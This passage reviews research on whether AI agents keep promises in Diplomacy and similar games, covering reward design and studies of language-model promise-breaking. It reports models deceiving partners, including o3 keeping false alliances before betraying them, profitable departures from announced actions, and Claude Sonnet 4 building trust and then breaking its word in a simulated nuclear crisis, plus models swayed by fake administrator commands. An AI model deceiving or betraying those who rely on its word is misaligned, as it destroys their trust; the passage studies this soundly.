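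A reward that includes other players' welfare instead penalizes a breach in proportion to the harm it does. If an agent's reward is its own score plus *w* times its partner's, it will avoid a breach that lowers the partner's score by *h* unless its own score rises by more than *w* × *h*. This is closer to human fairness than a penalty based on rarity, and it resembles the equal-score goal that worked well for He and colleagues' negotiators.

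However, such a reward gives no weight to the promise itself. With *w* set to 1, the agent would break any promise if doing so gained it even slightly more than its partner lost. In Diplomacy, the seven scores always sum to 1, so an agent that cared equally about all seven players would also be indifferent between every possible outcome. Its designers would have to decide whose welfare counts more.

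### Language models that play Diplomacy

General-purpose language models can now play Diplomacy while exchanging messages with other players. They have learned from a vast amount of human writing, and their training may have included a KL penalty, but nothing keeps their moves close to those in records of human Diplomacy games.

In Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, the models receive a written description of the board and a list of legal moves. The researchers tested how well four of them kept their promises while playing France against other language models. In eight games per model, one copy of GPT-4o identified France's promises and another checked them against its next orders. On average, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2% of its promises and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 broke 51.2%. The rates varied greatly with the type of promise:

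| Model | Defence promises broken | Neutrality promises broken | Joint-attack promises broken | Support promises broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Mistral Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

Kimi K2 promised joint attacks about twice as often as the others, but this explains little of the difference in how often they broke promises. With Gemini's mix of promises, Kimi K2 would still have broken about 48% of its promises.

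Duffy and colleagues think the pattern suggests that the models understand the strategic disadvantages of keeping a promise, because they keep promises that are easy to keep and break those that limit their freedom. Incompetence could also explain much of the pattern, since a model can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing but has to write a correct order to keep a promise of support. The researchers found that language models without special training seldom used support orders and often got them wrong, and their method counts a failure to act as a broken promise. The judges were also imperfect, agreeing on 84% of messages in a small check. These rates can't be compared with the 1.5% that *More Victories, Less Cooperation* found for people, because that figure is a share of all messages, not of promises.

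Another result suggests that relationships may restrain some models. OpenAI's o3 outscored Kimi K2 by 3.1 points on the researchers' scale in games without messages, but by only 0.65 in games with them. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3 was reluctant to take territory from its allies. That would be a sign that o3 followed a norm even when breaking it would have helped, but the 0.65-point gap is too uncertain to support a firm conclusion.

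The models were also easy to influence in ways that would work on few people. In one experiment, a model playing Turkey tried to win over six hostile powers, all played by Mistral Small. Pretending to issue an administrator's command worked in 31% of attempts, and lying worked in 11%. Appeals to fairness rarely worked.

*Would Your LLM Ever Lie to You?* (2025) describes dozens of public games between language models that the news and software company Every ran and streamed online. OpenAI's o3 maintained false alliances for dozens of turns before betraying its partners, while Anthropic's Claude models kept seeking peace even when it meant losing. These are anecdotes, and although the Claude models seem to have followed a norm even when it hurt their chances, their behaviour could equally reflect a general preference for agreeable text.

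Training on human games can make a language model negotiate more like a person. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) compared models' messages with those in 4,000 games between people. The models' tactics differed from people's at first, but became more similar after training on the human messages. The models did not play the game, so the study did not test whether their moves or reliability changed too.

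Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested more directly whether models keep their word when breaking it benefits them. They gave nine language models six simple games in which each player announces an action and then privately chooses one. In one game, players contribute up to five tokens to a shared fund, and a player who has announced five can gain by giving nothing. The models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of cases on average. In games with only two options, they made profitable departures more than 70% of the time.

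Some of these departures did no harm, and the researchers classify them separately. They also assigned the announcements, so a model might not have treated them as its own promises. In most cases, the models' written reasoning showed no awareness of breaking a promise. Shi and colleagues think this looks more like pursuing points without reflection than deliberate deception.

Public contests in other games are less informative about norms because their rules often require deception. *So Long Sucker* covers 162 games between four models in which a player has to betray an ally to win. *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026) describes matches of Blood on the Clocktower, where evil players have to lie about their roles. A model that lies well in these games is playing as the other players expect.

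A simulated nuclear crisis offers a better test, because the models could choose whether to act as they had announced. Tom's Guide's *Quand nos IA simulent une crise nucléaire, elles mentent, bluffent* reports on 21 games that Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran with three models. Claude Sonnet 4 did what it had announced while the stakes were low, which built up its credibility and gave a partner good reason to trust it, but it consistently broke its word once nuclear weapons were involved.
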